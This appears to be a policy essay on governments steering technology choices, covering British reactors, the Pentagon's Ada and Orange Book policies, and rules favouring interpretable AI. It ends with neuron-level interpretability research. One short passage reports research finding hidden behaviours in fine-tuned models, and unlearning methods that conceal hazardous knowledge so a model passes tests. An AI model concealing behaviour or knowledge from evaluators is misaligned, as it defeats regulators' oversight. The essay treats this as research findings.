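Nearly all of that 7% gap depended on the assumption that the AGR could refuel while running. The assessors added about 6.5% to the cost of the American reactor because it had to shut down to refuel. Without this penalty, its cost would have been about 0.459 pence, almost exactly the same as the AGR's. Patterson reports that by 1985 no operator had managed to refuel a commercial AGR's whole core while it was producing power. The assessors were also comparing a boiling-water design that had already run commercially at 200 megawatts with an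 AGR that would have to be some 20 times the size of its pilot plant.

Some officials had doubts at the time, which *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023) traces through government archives. Sir Alec Cairncross, head of the Government Economic Service, suspected that the assessment was biased. His colleagues at the Treasury wondered how the AGR had become competitive so quickly but felt they lacked the technical knowledge to object. Scientific advisers at the Ministry of Power could not check the claim that British reactors were cheaper, because the electricity board refused to give them the data. Other officials in the same ministry feared that the design of the pressure vessel, the huge container around the core, was essentially unfinished, but the Treasury never heard about this. In October 1966, the Chancellor, James Callaghan, told his officials that it would be unwise to disrupt the programme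 and damage its export prospects.

Nobody could be sure how a full-size advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR) would behave, but much of what ministers needed to know was already known within the government. The US Environmental Protection Agency could subpoena test data and hear from rival suppliers, but the British government relied mainly on the Atomic Energy Authority (AEA), which in the early 1960s employed more than 41,000 people and received about a third of the state's civil research money. Two of the three industrial groups bidding to build Dungeness B offered American designs as well as AGRs, but the AEA had far more influence over ministers.

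The worry about the pressure vessel proved justified. Its steel lining distorted during construction and the boilers no longer fitted. Workers had to dismantle and rebuild the upper half of the lining's walls, and the boilers needed redesigning. The company that won the contract had collapsed by 1970, the year Dungeness B was supposed to open. The station started up in December 1982, and its construction cost more than doubled even after adjusting for inflation.

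Britain's electricity boards ordered four more advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR) stations before the first, Dungeness B, had produced any power. The first four stations used three different designs, so builders could apply little of what they learned on one to the next. In 1974 the government chose another British design, a heavy-water reactor that existed only as a 100-megawatt prototype. It dropped that plan within four years and approved two more AGR stations. No other country bought an AGR.

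### What the AGR cost

In 1977 the economist David Henderson published *Two British Errors*, which estimated the losses from the AGR programme and Concorde, the supersonic airliner. He compared the AGRs year by year with a programme of light-water reactors, including interest. His upper estimate for the AGR's extra cost was £2.1 billion in 1975 prices, or about £12.5 billion in 2007 money. He estimated the combined loss on the two projects at £4.4 billion, at least 12 times what all British universities spent on research and development in a year.

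The estimate depends heavily on what light-water reactors would have cost Britain. Soft Machines reports that Henderson's figure implied a cost of about £800 million in 1987 prices for a plant like Sizewell B, which actually cost about £2 billion. The gap suggests that his figure for light-water reactors was too low, although Sizewell B is not a fair measure of 1965 costs because it came after Three Mile Island and was the only one of its kind in Britain. Henderson may also have erred in the other direction by assuming that AGRs would be five years late on average and that nothing further would go wrong, which Myddelton calls a charitable assumption.

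The last two AGR stations went better. Soft Machines says that Torness, in Scotland, took eight years to build, the same as Sizewell B, and gives its budget as £1.1 billion in 1980 prices, which is similar to Sizewell's cost. However, that budget dates from the year construction began, and the final cost is hard to establish. Hansard (1980) records that when a member of Parliament asked what the AGR programme had cost, a minister gave a figure of £1,100 million that left out interest during construction, which is a large part of the cost of a station running 12 years late.

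In *The UK: same as it ever was* (2013), Henderson wrote that his estimates were "arguably not far off the mark". He blamed over-centralisation and the readiness of governments, press and public to accept official scientific advice. Britain almost certainly lost money by choosing the AGR when it did, though the exact sum is doubtful. The electricity board itself concluded in 1973 that AGRs cost about 25% more than light-water reactors. This judgement is as much about a rushed programme as about the design, and it is not evidence of whether the AGR is safer.

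### France changes its mind

France also began with gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactors that ran on natural uranium, and President de Gaulle valued the independence this gave the country. The state's atomic energy commission defended the design, but Électricité de France, the state power company, increasingly wanted light-water reactors because it expected them to be cheaper. The government sided with the power company in 1969, after de Gaulle had resigned. France then built dozens of pressurised-water reactors, at first under licence from Westinghouse, and came to get most of its electricity from them.

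A state can therefore reverse its choice of design, even when national pride is involved. Switching was easier for France because it had only a handful of gas-cooled power reactors, the customer wanted to switch, and American taxpayers and manufacturers had already paid for much of the development of an alternative. France switched mainly for reasons of cost, and it adopted the dominant design, so it did not escape the lock-in that Cowan describes.

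### Does the comparison hold for AI?

These cases show that governments can decide which reactor design wins. The US Navy did so without trying, and France did so twice. But the cases do not show that a government can tell which design is safest. Ministers and admirals seldom chose mainly on safety, and even 60 years of operation have not produced a clear safety ranking.

Nuclear technology may be a poor guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, mostly from weapons, treaties and safety regulation rather than the choice between reactor designs. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses across the economy, that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that private companies lead the field and that AI changes much faster. Hatz replies that drawing a cautionary lesson requires less similarity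 between the two technologies than copying a policy does.

That reply works for the lesson about ignorance. The AEA's control over information did not depend on anything peculiar to reactors, and a government that asks an AI developer to compare its own design with a rival's would have the same problem. The faster pace of AI development could help or hurt a regulator. Britain had ordered five AGR stations before it could learn from the first. Developers train AI systems in months, so a regulator could see how a new design performs before committing to it, but by then developers might have moved on to another.

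The lesson about government power applies less well to AI. The US Navy could give light-water reactors a head start because the government controlled the fuel, paid for the research and was the first customer. Private companies pay for most AI development and sell to millions of buyers, so a government that bought only one kind of AI system would have much less influence over which kind became dominant.

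## The Pentagon's requirements for the Ada language and for verified software

In the 1970s the US Defense Department had much the same position in software that its navy had held in reactors. It was a dominant customer and paid for much of the research, so it could hope to decide what suppliers built. To get more reliable and more secure software, it required contractors to write their programs in Ada, a language it had commissioned. It also published a scale for rating the security of commercial computer systems, with a mathematical proof required for the top grade. It had dropped both policies by the end of the 1990s.

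### Why the Pentagon wanted one language

The Pentagon's first concern was cost. GAO's *Programming Language* (1989), an audit for Congress, reports that in 1974 software development cost the Pentagon more than $3 billion a year, and that its systems used over 300 programming languages. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) cites an estimate of at least 450 languages and dialects. Each language needed its own tools and trained staff, and often only the company that had written a system could maintain it.

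In 1975 the department began work on a single language for embedded computers, which are built into larger machines such as missiles and aircraft. No existing language met its requirements, so it paid four contractors to design candidates, published the designs for comment, and in 1979 chose the one by Jean Ichbiah's team at Cii-Honeywell Bull. Because outside experts could criticise the designs, the contest was much more open than Britain's choice of the AGR.

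Ada catches many mistakes that other languages of its time let through, some of them before the program runs. A programmer can declare that one number is a distance in feet and another a distance in metres, and the compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions) will reject code that adds them. Other checks happen while the program runs. Suppose a faulty program tries to write to the eleventh entry of a ten-entry table. An Ada program stops the operation and passes control to a recovery routine, if the programmer has written one. A program in C, a popular alternative, may overwrite whatever comes next in memory and keep running, perhaps crashing much later or giving an attacker a way in. The National Research Council compared the 1995 version of Ada with C, C++ and Java, and judged Ada technically the best for critical systems that must respond in real time.

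### From preference to law

In 1983 the Pentagon ordered new mission-critical programs to use Ada before good compilers were available. Those took several years to appear, and the early ones were large, slow, unreliable and expensive, so most new systems still used other languages. By contrast, when the EPA pushed carmakers to fit catalytic converters, it also made sure that petrol stations would sell the unleaded petrol they needed.

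The Department of Defense then widened the rule. Its *Computer Programming Language Policy* (1987) made Ada the single language for weapons, intelligence and command systems. Elsewhere Ada was the default, and a project could use another approved language only if that would cost less over the system's lifetime. Projects seeking an exception had to request a waiver and support it with cost and risk analyses. Congress thought the switch was still too slow and passed a law, quoted in GAO's *Programming Language* (1991), that required Ada for all Defense Department software after 1 June 1991 "where cost effective", unless an official granted a special exemption.

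Few projects asked for a waiver. The National Research Council found that the services had granted only 31 since 1992, even though they approved most requests. Yet C, which had never been on the approved list, made up 22% of the department's mission-critical code in conventional high-level languages in 1994. Some of that code was probably older than the rule, but many projects had ignored the rule. Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) noted that no Pentagon official had cracked down on developers who skipped the waiver. Other projects used Ada where it made no economic sense because their managers feared that asking for a waiver would look bad.

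Stricter enforcement might not have helped. The National Research Council concluded that the officials in charge could handle the few waiver requests they received, but lacked the expertise to judge the number that full compliance would have produced. The services also disagreed about when a project needed a waiver. According to GAO, some policies required one for any code in a language other than Ada, and others only when such code exceeded a certain share. A rule that allows sensible exceptions needs people who can recognise them, and budget cuts in the early 1990s had apparently driven many of the Pentagon's software experts into industry.

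### Did Ada make software better?

For years the Pentagon collected almost no evidence on whether Ada saved money. In 1989 GAO reported that the department had not shown any savings and could not produce a complete list of its Ada projects. GAO could identify about $391 million of spending on organisations and projects that supported the switch to Ada.

The National Research Council later gathered what figures it could find. The table shows defects per 1,000 lines of code.

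| Type of software | Ada | C | C++ | Fortran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers and programming tools | 0.10 | 0.68 | – | – |
| NASA flight calculations | 2.1 | – | – | 4.8 |
| Military information systems | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | – |
| Embedded weapons software | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | – |

The compiler figures come from a 1995 study by Stephen Zeigler of a single large project, with more than a million lines in each language. Ada needed about 16% more lines to provide the same feature. After correcting for this, C had 5.9 times as many defects per feature and cost 1.37 times as much. Zeigler found that differences in the programmers' ability or the difficulty of the work probably did not explain the gap. But his employer, Rational, sold Ada tools. The National Research Council's committee disclosed that its members included representatives of Rational and another Ada vendor.

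NASA's Ada projects at first looked much cheaper than its Fortran ones because the Ada teams reused more code. When the Fortran teams copied that practice, they made similar savings, but Ada's defect rate stayed at less than half of Fortran's. Boeing, which used Ada for 70% of the code developed for its 777 airliner, found no correlation between a system's language and its number of problems. Both Zeigler and NASA concluded that other factors, such as how programmers checked their code, mattered more than the choice of language.

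Ada probably did reduce defects, since nearly all the comparisons found fewer in Ada code and the language's checks would explain why. The evidence on cost is weaker. In the military information systems, Ada code cost $30 a line and C code $25, and the figures for military software came from a private database that outsiders could not examine. The Pentagon had therefore required Ada for a decade without learning much about how well it worked.

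### The market outgrows the Pentagon

The department had hoped that Ada would spread to commercial software, which would have brought cheaper tools and a larger supply of programmers. The National Research Council cites an estimate that Ada accounted for only 2% of computer applications in the United States. Ada made up less than 3% of the references to languages and tools in the job advertisements of two big newspapers, while C and C++ each made up more than 23%. Only 6 of the country's 53 leading computer science programmes taught Ada.

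The National Academies say that the amount of code the Pentagon has in service has grown more than tenfold every decade. But the commercial market also grew enormously, and increasing returns then worked against Ada much as they work against technology B in Arthur's table. New processors usually got a C compiler first and an Ada compiler last. Vendors of database and graphics software often took months or years longer to support Ada than C, so a payroll or logistics project that used Ada cut itself off from a growing stock of commercial software. Programmers also worried that learning Ada would limit their careers.

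Weapons software was different because hardly any commercial software existed for guiding a missile, the Pentagon dominated the market, and its contractors already had experienced Ada programmers. The National Research Council concluded that Ada gave the Pentagon an advantage in weapons software but not in fields that commercial products dominated. It recommended keeping the requirement only for "warfighting" software and spending about $15 million a year to support the language. If the Pentagon would not fund that support, the council recommended dropping the requirement altogether.

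The Pentagon took the second course. Paige (1997), the assistant secretary who had requested the study, told projects in the memo *Use of the Ada Programming Language* to choose languages on engineering grounds and stop requesting waivers. Brown (1997), in *Weight of 1997-04-29 Paige Memo*, confirmed that the order took effect when signed. The office that managed Ada was due to close the next year, according to Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998). Ada remained in use, however. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Ada business rebounds in post-mandate software world* quotes a vendor who saw customers adopting it in yachts and video systems, where it was not required.

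### The Orange Book

The Pentagon's other policy was about secrecy. Around 1970 the Air Force wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share without anyone reading files above their level. In 1972 a panel of experts proposed putting all the access checks into one component that nobody could tamper with or bypass, and keeping it small enough to analyze completely. Such a component became known as a security kernel.

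The government first paid contractors to build these systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to grade commercial products, hoping that computer makers would compete for the higher grades (Lipner, 2015, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*). It published the criteria in August 1983, and a revised version became a Defense Department standard in 1985 (Chokhani, 1992). People called the criteria the Orange Book because of the cover.

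The classes build on one another. The table's last column gives the number of evaluations completed at each class between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same product.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| D | None (minimal protection) | – |
| C1 | Users can decide who may read their files | 1 |
| C2 | Tighter control of access, with records of who did what | 32 |
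| B1 | Labels for secrecy levels, with rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Formal verification that the specification fits the model | 4 |

Even A1 required only a proof about the design. Drafts of the Orange Book included a higher class, A2, that would have required a proof about the program's code, but the final version reduced this to a section on future possibilities. In the early 1980s a trained specialist could verify perhaps two to six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

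Robert Boyer and J Moore, who developed software for checking proofs, thought the compromise was nonsense. They argued that a verified design deserved no trust until somebody had shown that the running program followed it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI, disagreed. He thought that proofs about code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that the quickest benefit came from finding flaws in the design. He also pointed out that by the time evaluators finished with a product, its maker would be several versions ahead. Both sides had a point. On some early projects, separate teams wrote the code and the formal specification, which gradually diverged.

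Very few products reached A1. Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure communications computer, was the first. Boeing and Gemini Computers later earned the rating for network products. Blacker, a set of devices for protecting a military network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after about five years of evaluation.

### Why the top grades failed

Some of the delay came from the evaluators. Lipner reports long arguments over what the criteria meant, even for the lower classes. IBM expected a C2 for its RACF security software, which an early draft of the criteria had named as an example of that class. RACF got a C1, apparently because it did not ensure that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones. Evaluators also demanded detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, and companies hired people to write them purely to satisfy the evaluators.

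Digital Equipment conceived a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and had a prototype by 1984, but full field tests did not begin until late 1989. By then, the hardware it was designed for was slow and expensive compared with newer VAX machines. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting office computers. Many customers had also moved from shared computers to individual workstations, which made securing shared computers less pressing. Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990, although the tests had gone well and its engineers believed it could earn an A1 rating.

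Lipner was the manager who cancelled it, so his explanation that there were too few customers is also a defence of his own decision. Some of his colleagues disagreed with the explanation, but Honeywell's experience supports it. The company sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMPs and never recovered its costs, and its marketing staff later estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with a B3. Export controls also made foreign sales harder. Government agencies asked for strong security in their requests for proposals, then often waived or weakened the requirement and bought something cheaper and newer.

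The government eventually lowered its target. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems by 1992, and most big vendors had their operating systems evaluated at that level. Features such as audit records are now common, but Lipner doubts that the Orange Book is the reason. In the late 1990s independent researchers found that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) had already warned that the criteria were not a complete basis for security. Lipner thinks the programme did more harm than good, mainly because the government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products.

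### The proof that came later

Research on verified kernels did succeed, but long after the market for A1 systems had collapsed. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program can do. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia proved that the 8,700 lines of C in a complete general-purpose kernel do exactly what its specification describes. This rules out whole classes of error, including the overrun table in the earlier example. The computer-checked proof was about 200,000 lines long. It took about 20 person-years, including the development of reusable tools, compared with 2.2 person-years to design and write the kernel.

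That is roughly two lines of code per working day, no faster than in the early 1980s, but this team finished, and it proved far more than A1 had required. The 2009 proof assumed, among other things, that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of low-level code were correct.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested such a kernel in a programme called HACMS, which began in 2012. Hired attackers first showed that they could take over an ordinary quadcopter drone. Engineers then rebuilt its software with verified components, and the attackers could not break in again, even with the source code. Boeing and its partners also put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter, the Little Bird. The attackers were given control of one part of its onboard software but could not reach the systems that flew the aircraft. A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a proof, but it tests assumptions that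 the proof relies on.

HACMS also showed a way to reduce the work of verification. At seL4's rate, verifying the 50 million lines of Ada in American weapons would take about 115,000 person-years. The helicopter's engineers instead verified a small kernel that kept the other programs apart, and left much of the existing software unverified. Whether the same approach could work for AI systems depends largely on whether anyone can write down what such a system should do.

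### Memory safety without a mandate

The American government is again trying to influence the choice of programming languages, this time mostly through advice. A memory-safe language, such as Rust or Java, prevents errors like the overrun table unless the programmer switches off the protection. C and C++ lack this protection. In 2019 Microsoft said that memory errors caused about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year. The National Security Agency recommended memory-safe languages in 2022, and the White House did the same in 2024. Later in 2024 the government's cybersecurity agency and the FBI urged software makers to publish a plan by the start of 2026 for dealing with memory errors in their existing products.

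This approach avoids several of the Ada mandate's mistakes. It specifies a property that many languages share, and companies had already adopted some of those languages for their own reasons, so the tools and programmers exist. The evidence for it is also better. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, after it moved most new development to memory-safe languages. Google had not rewritten most of the old code. It found that old code becomes safer as engineers find and fix its errors, so changing the language of new code brought most of the benefit.

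The obstacle for older code has always been the cost of conversion. In 1997 the National Research Council saw no quick or cheap way to translate the Pentagon's 50 million lines of Ada into another language. AI is now making conversion faster and cheaper. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer, supervising the AI model Claude, took 11 days to convert the Bun programming toolkit, about 535,000 lines, to Rust from Zig, a language without Rust's guarantees. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub took about three and a half months to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent in more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support. He or she estimated that the AI cost roughly $120,000 and thought the job would previously have taken a full team one or two years.

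GitHub's bill came to about 15 cents a line. At that price, the AI alone would cost $7.5 million for translating 50 million lines, half of what the National Research Council wanted the Pentagon to spend on supporting Ada each year. The total cost would be much higher, because engineers would have to retest every weapon, and they have fewer chances to find mistakes in a missile than in a programming toolkit. But even $75 million would be a small sum for the Pentagon.

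Cheap conversion between programming languages would have removed some of the Ada mandate's worst problems. AI could have written the missing connections between Ada and commercial software, and a shortage of Ada programmers would have mattered less. A mistaken choice of language would also have been easier to reverse, which weakens the argument for waiting for evidence before imposing a mandate. The Pentagon could have produced that evidence by converting the same program into two languages and counting the defects in each version.

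Cheap conversion would not have fixed the enforcement. Officials who could not judge a waiver request would have had as much trouble judging a translation, and a contractor can comply with a language rule without making anything safer. Rust, for instance, lets programmers bypass some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe", so a hasty conversion could leave many of the old dangers in place. Cheap conversion also makes a mandate less necessary, and Bun and GitHub both switched without one.

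The savings are more limited for AI itself. An AI agent can rewrite the ordinary software around a model, such as the programs that monitor it or connect it to other tools. But a developer who wanted a model with a different basic design would usually have to train it again and pay for the computing power.

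## Buying and requiring AI that people can interpret

Pentagon officials could easily tell whether a program was written in the programming language Ada. A government that wanted to buy or require interpretable AI would have a harder job, partly because "interpretable" can describe both models simple enough for a person to follow every step and opaque models that researchers analyse after training. A rule would change which systems companies build if it favoured the simple models, but if it accepted analysis after training, it might do little more than create demand for explanations.

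### The case for models simple enough to read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, is an influential argument for readable models. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether police will arrest a defendant again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a model trained on records from Broward County, Florida. That model predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts none. The two models were about equally accurate on the Florida data.

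The learning procedure keeps the model short by minimising the share of cases that the model gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, the procedure adds a rule only when that rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best short model takes more computation and expertise than fitting a complicated one, so many organisations don't try.

Rudin objects to keeping a complicated model and building a second, simpler one to explain it. The simpler model can't always match the original, because then it could replace it. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the reader can't tell which. Even when they agree, the explanation may give the wrong reason. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks this was a mistake. Criminal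 history and age correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't.

Long formulas also make typing errors more likely. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin argues that the usual defence of complicated models, that they are more accurate, is often false for data that come as a table of meaningful facts, such as age, income and past payments. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1%. Readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and fixing those mistakes improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. She accepts that deep neural networks have a big advantage with images, where it is also harder to say what a readable model would look like. Language is at least as difficult.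 Nobody has a short list of rules that can write software, so her argument applies much better to credit scoring and bail than to the general-purpose systems that worry most safety researchers.

Rudin suggests two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. The milder one would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

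Under the ban, a regulator wouldn't need to know in advance which design is best. A university or a rival company could build the interpretable model and show that it is as accurate, much as catalyst makers gave the EPA evidence against the carmakers. But somebody has to pay for that work, and Rudin sees no obvious way to profit from a model that anyone can copy. She proposes a lump-sum payment for releasing one to the public. The regulator would also have to decide what counts as equally accurate. Small differences matter to a lender with $10 billion in loans, which saves $10 million if a better model cuts its loss rate by a tenth of a percentage point.

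### Duties to explain

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that refuse somebody credit to state their main reasons in writing. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. Congress wanted to discourage discrimination and help people correct mistakes. The duty is fairly shallow, though, because a lender can cite a factor such as "age of automobile" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

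*Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), applied this duty to AI. It told lenders not to use algorithms too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons. Lenders could use explanations that approximate the model, but only if they could check how accurate the approximation was, which the CFPB warned might be impossible for less interpretable models. Strict enforcement would have amounted to a ban on lenders using the most opaque designs. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal was "not necessarily final", according to a CFPB statement in the Maine Credit Union League's *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. The Act still applies, but lenders are less sure how officials would treat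 an opaque model. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has issued its own AI guidance. The campaign group Better Markets complains that this guidance ignores the risk of algorithms refusing loans without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

European law has developed in a similar direction. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes the leading case, in which an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the credit agency had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor an account of every computational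 step would be enough. The ruling therefore requires an explanation the customer can understand, which a readable model would not automatically provide.

Two articles of the EU's AI Act go further on paper. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make certain important decisions about them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. From January 2027, earlier than either EU date, banks in Colorado must disclose when AI affects a decision about a customer, according to Crosman's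 *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026).

| Rule or proposal | What it demands | Can a company keep an opaque model? |
|---|---|---|
| US credit notices | Specific and accurate main reasons for a refusal | Yes, if it can get accurate reasons from the model |
| EU data protection law | An understandable account of the data and procedure | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Output that the organisation using the system can interpret | Probably, with good documentation and tools |
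| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes |
| Colorado's law | The data behind a refusal, and a way to correct errors | Yes |
| Rudin's reporting duty | The accuracy of readable models on the same task | Yes, but it has to try a readable one |
| Rudin's ban | A readable model wherever one is equally accurate | Only if no readable model matches it |

### What lenders did

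Lenders that use machine learning often keep a black-box model and add tools to explain it, according to FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023). One popular tool, SHAP, divides the difference between an applicant's score and the average score among the factors the model uses. If the average applicant scores 70 and a rejected one scores 50, SHAP might attribute 12 of the missing 20 points to late payments, 5 to high debts and 3 to a short credit history. The lender then lists the largest items in the rejection notice. The division depends on choices such as which applicants to use as the comparison, so the same model can yield different reasons for the same refusal.

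*Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* nevertheless concludes that SHAP gives a lender enough information for a lawful notice, even when the model combines two hundred decision trees. It also gives the lenders' answer to Rudin, which is that complicated models predict defaults better and so reduce losses. Zest AI sells lenders explanations for complex credit models, so it would lose customers if they agreed with Rudin. Its white paper *Model Explainability—Re-explained* promises to show why interpretable models "frequently fail to meet expectations".

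The duty to explain clearly did not keep complicated models out of American lending. A FinRegLab survey found that banks and other lenders were using machine learning to decide on loans, and that many more firms were looking closely at it. It is harder to tell whether the duty slowed its adoption, because the duty covers lenders across the country, so there is no obvious comparison group. Some lenders may have kept traditional scorecards because they made the notices easier to write. In Britain, a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of financial firms used AI and that 46% of those only partly understood it, according to IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*.

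What customers gain is also uncertain. SmarterArticles cites work by three researchers in Germany who showed that the most popular explanation methods cannot reveal whether a decision was wrong. An applicant may learn that late payments lowered her score by 12 points and still not know whether that deduction was fair. She could at least check whether she had really paid late, which is part of what Congress wanted.

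### Paying extra for interpretability

For the most advanced AI systems, the main proposal is to use government spending to promote interpretability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo by a policy fellow, notes that AI companies expected to need five to ten years to reliably understand the insides of their models, while some experts expected AI with human-level general abilities as early as 2027.

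The Federation wants the US government to make interpretability research a strategic priority and to support it with grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy early products. It also proposes that agencies such as DARPA sign agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to jointly test systems intended for high-stakes uses. They would attack the systems, then study the weaknesses they found by examining how the systems work internally. The Federation also wants federal buyers to prefer more interpretable systems, especially for national security work, which they could do by counting poor understanding of a system as part of its cost.

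The memo gives no figures for this adjustment, but suppose one company offers an opaque system for 100 and another offers an interpretable one for 112. The opaque system wins on price alone. If the agency adds a 15% charge for opacity, the opaque bid rises to 115 and the interpretable one wins, as it would with any charge above 12%.

Real bids would be harder to sort because no advanced system is completely readable or completely opaque. The Federation expects a "gradient of interpretability", so an agency would need to score each system, say from 0 to 1, and scale the charge to match. If the opaque system scores 0, its adjusted price is still 115. If its rival scores 0.85, the agency adds 15% of the full charge, which brings the rival's price to about 114.5, and the rival wins. If the rival scores 0.80, its price comes to about 115.4 and it loses. A difference of 0.05 in the score decides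 the contract, and a losing company could fairly ask how the agency set the score.

At present nobody could give a good answer. The Federation concedes that defining a ranking is "currently challenging" and that even starting work on standard measures may be premature. The 15% is also hard to justify. It would be about right if opacity added a 3% chance of a failure that cost five times the contract price, but estimating that added chance requires a record of how often interpretable systems avoid failures that opaque ones suffer.

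The research money and joint testing don't depend on a score, and the Federation hopes they would eventually help produce one. That makes them much safer first steps, and the purchasing preference could come later.

### How much researchers can read

Research on individual neurons, the simple units that make up a network, suggests that a usable score is far off. Researchers once hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept. Then they found neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and began training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. This partly resembles the practice that Rudin criticises, because the researcher ends up studying an approximation of the model.

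Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire now thinks the field gave up on neurons too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, Cammarata recalls that a 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata tentatively estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job.

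Other work supports the general direction. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts: text about the biblical Gospel of John, and text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

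Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) by Curt Tigges and colleagues, tested whether written descriptions of neurons predict what they do. Given only a neuron's description, a model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons do mix unrelated things.

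That last experiment makes the model sound simpler than it is. The research group inneratom-ai ran a similar test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). Within each family of standard models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to process each token (a word or part of a word), but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Rudin judges simple models by whether a person can hold all their parts in mind, and puts the limit at about nine. Knowing what nearly every neuron does would be progress, but nobody could follow a decision by reading 286,000 of them for each token. Software would have to summarise them, and somebody would have to check the summaries.

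Interpretability tools are already useful for some inspections. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that examining neurons helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in models that had gone through extra training. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it rather than remove it. Without this kind of inspection, a developer could pass a regulator's test by showing that the model fails to answer. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

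Design also affects how readable a network is, so a government could in principle favour more readable designs. When Cammarata retrained an old image model with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. Anthropic had earlier designed a new component specifically to make language models more readable. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, it raised the share of neurons that people could quickly explain from 35% to 60% with no loss of performance, but may have made other features harder to find.

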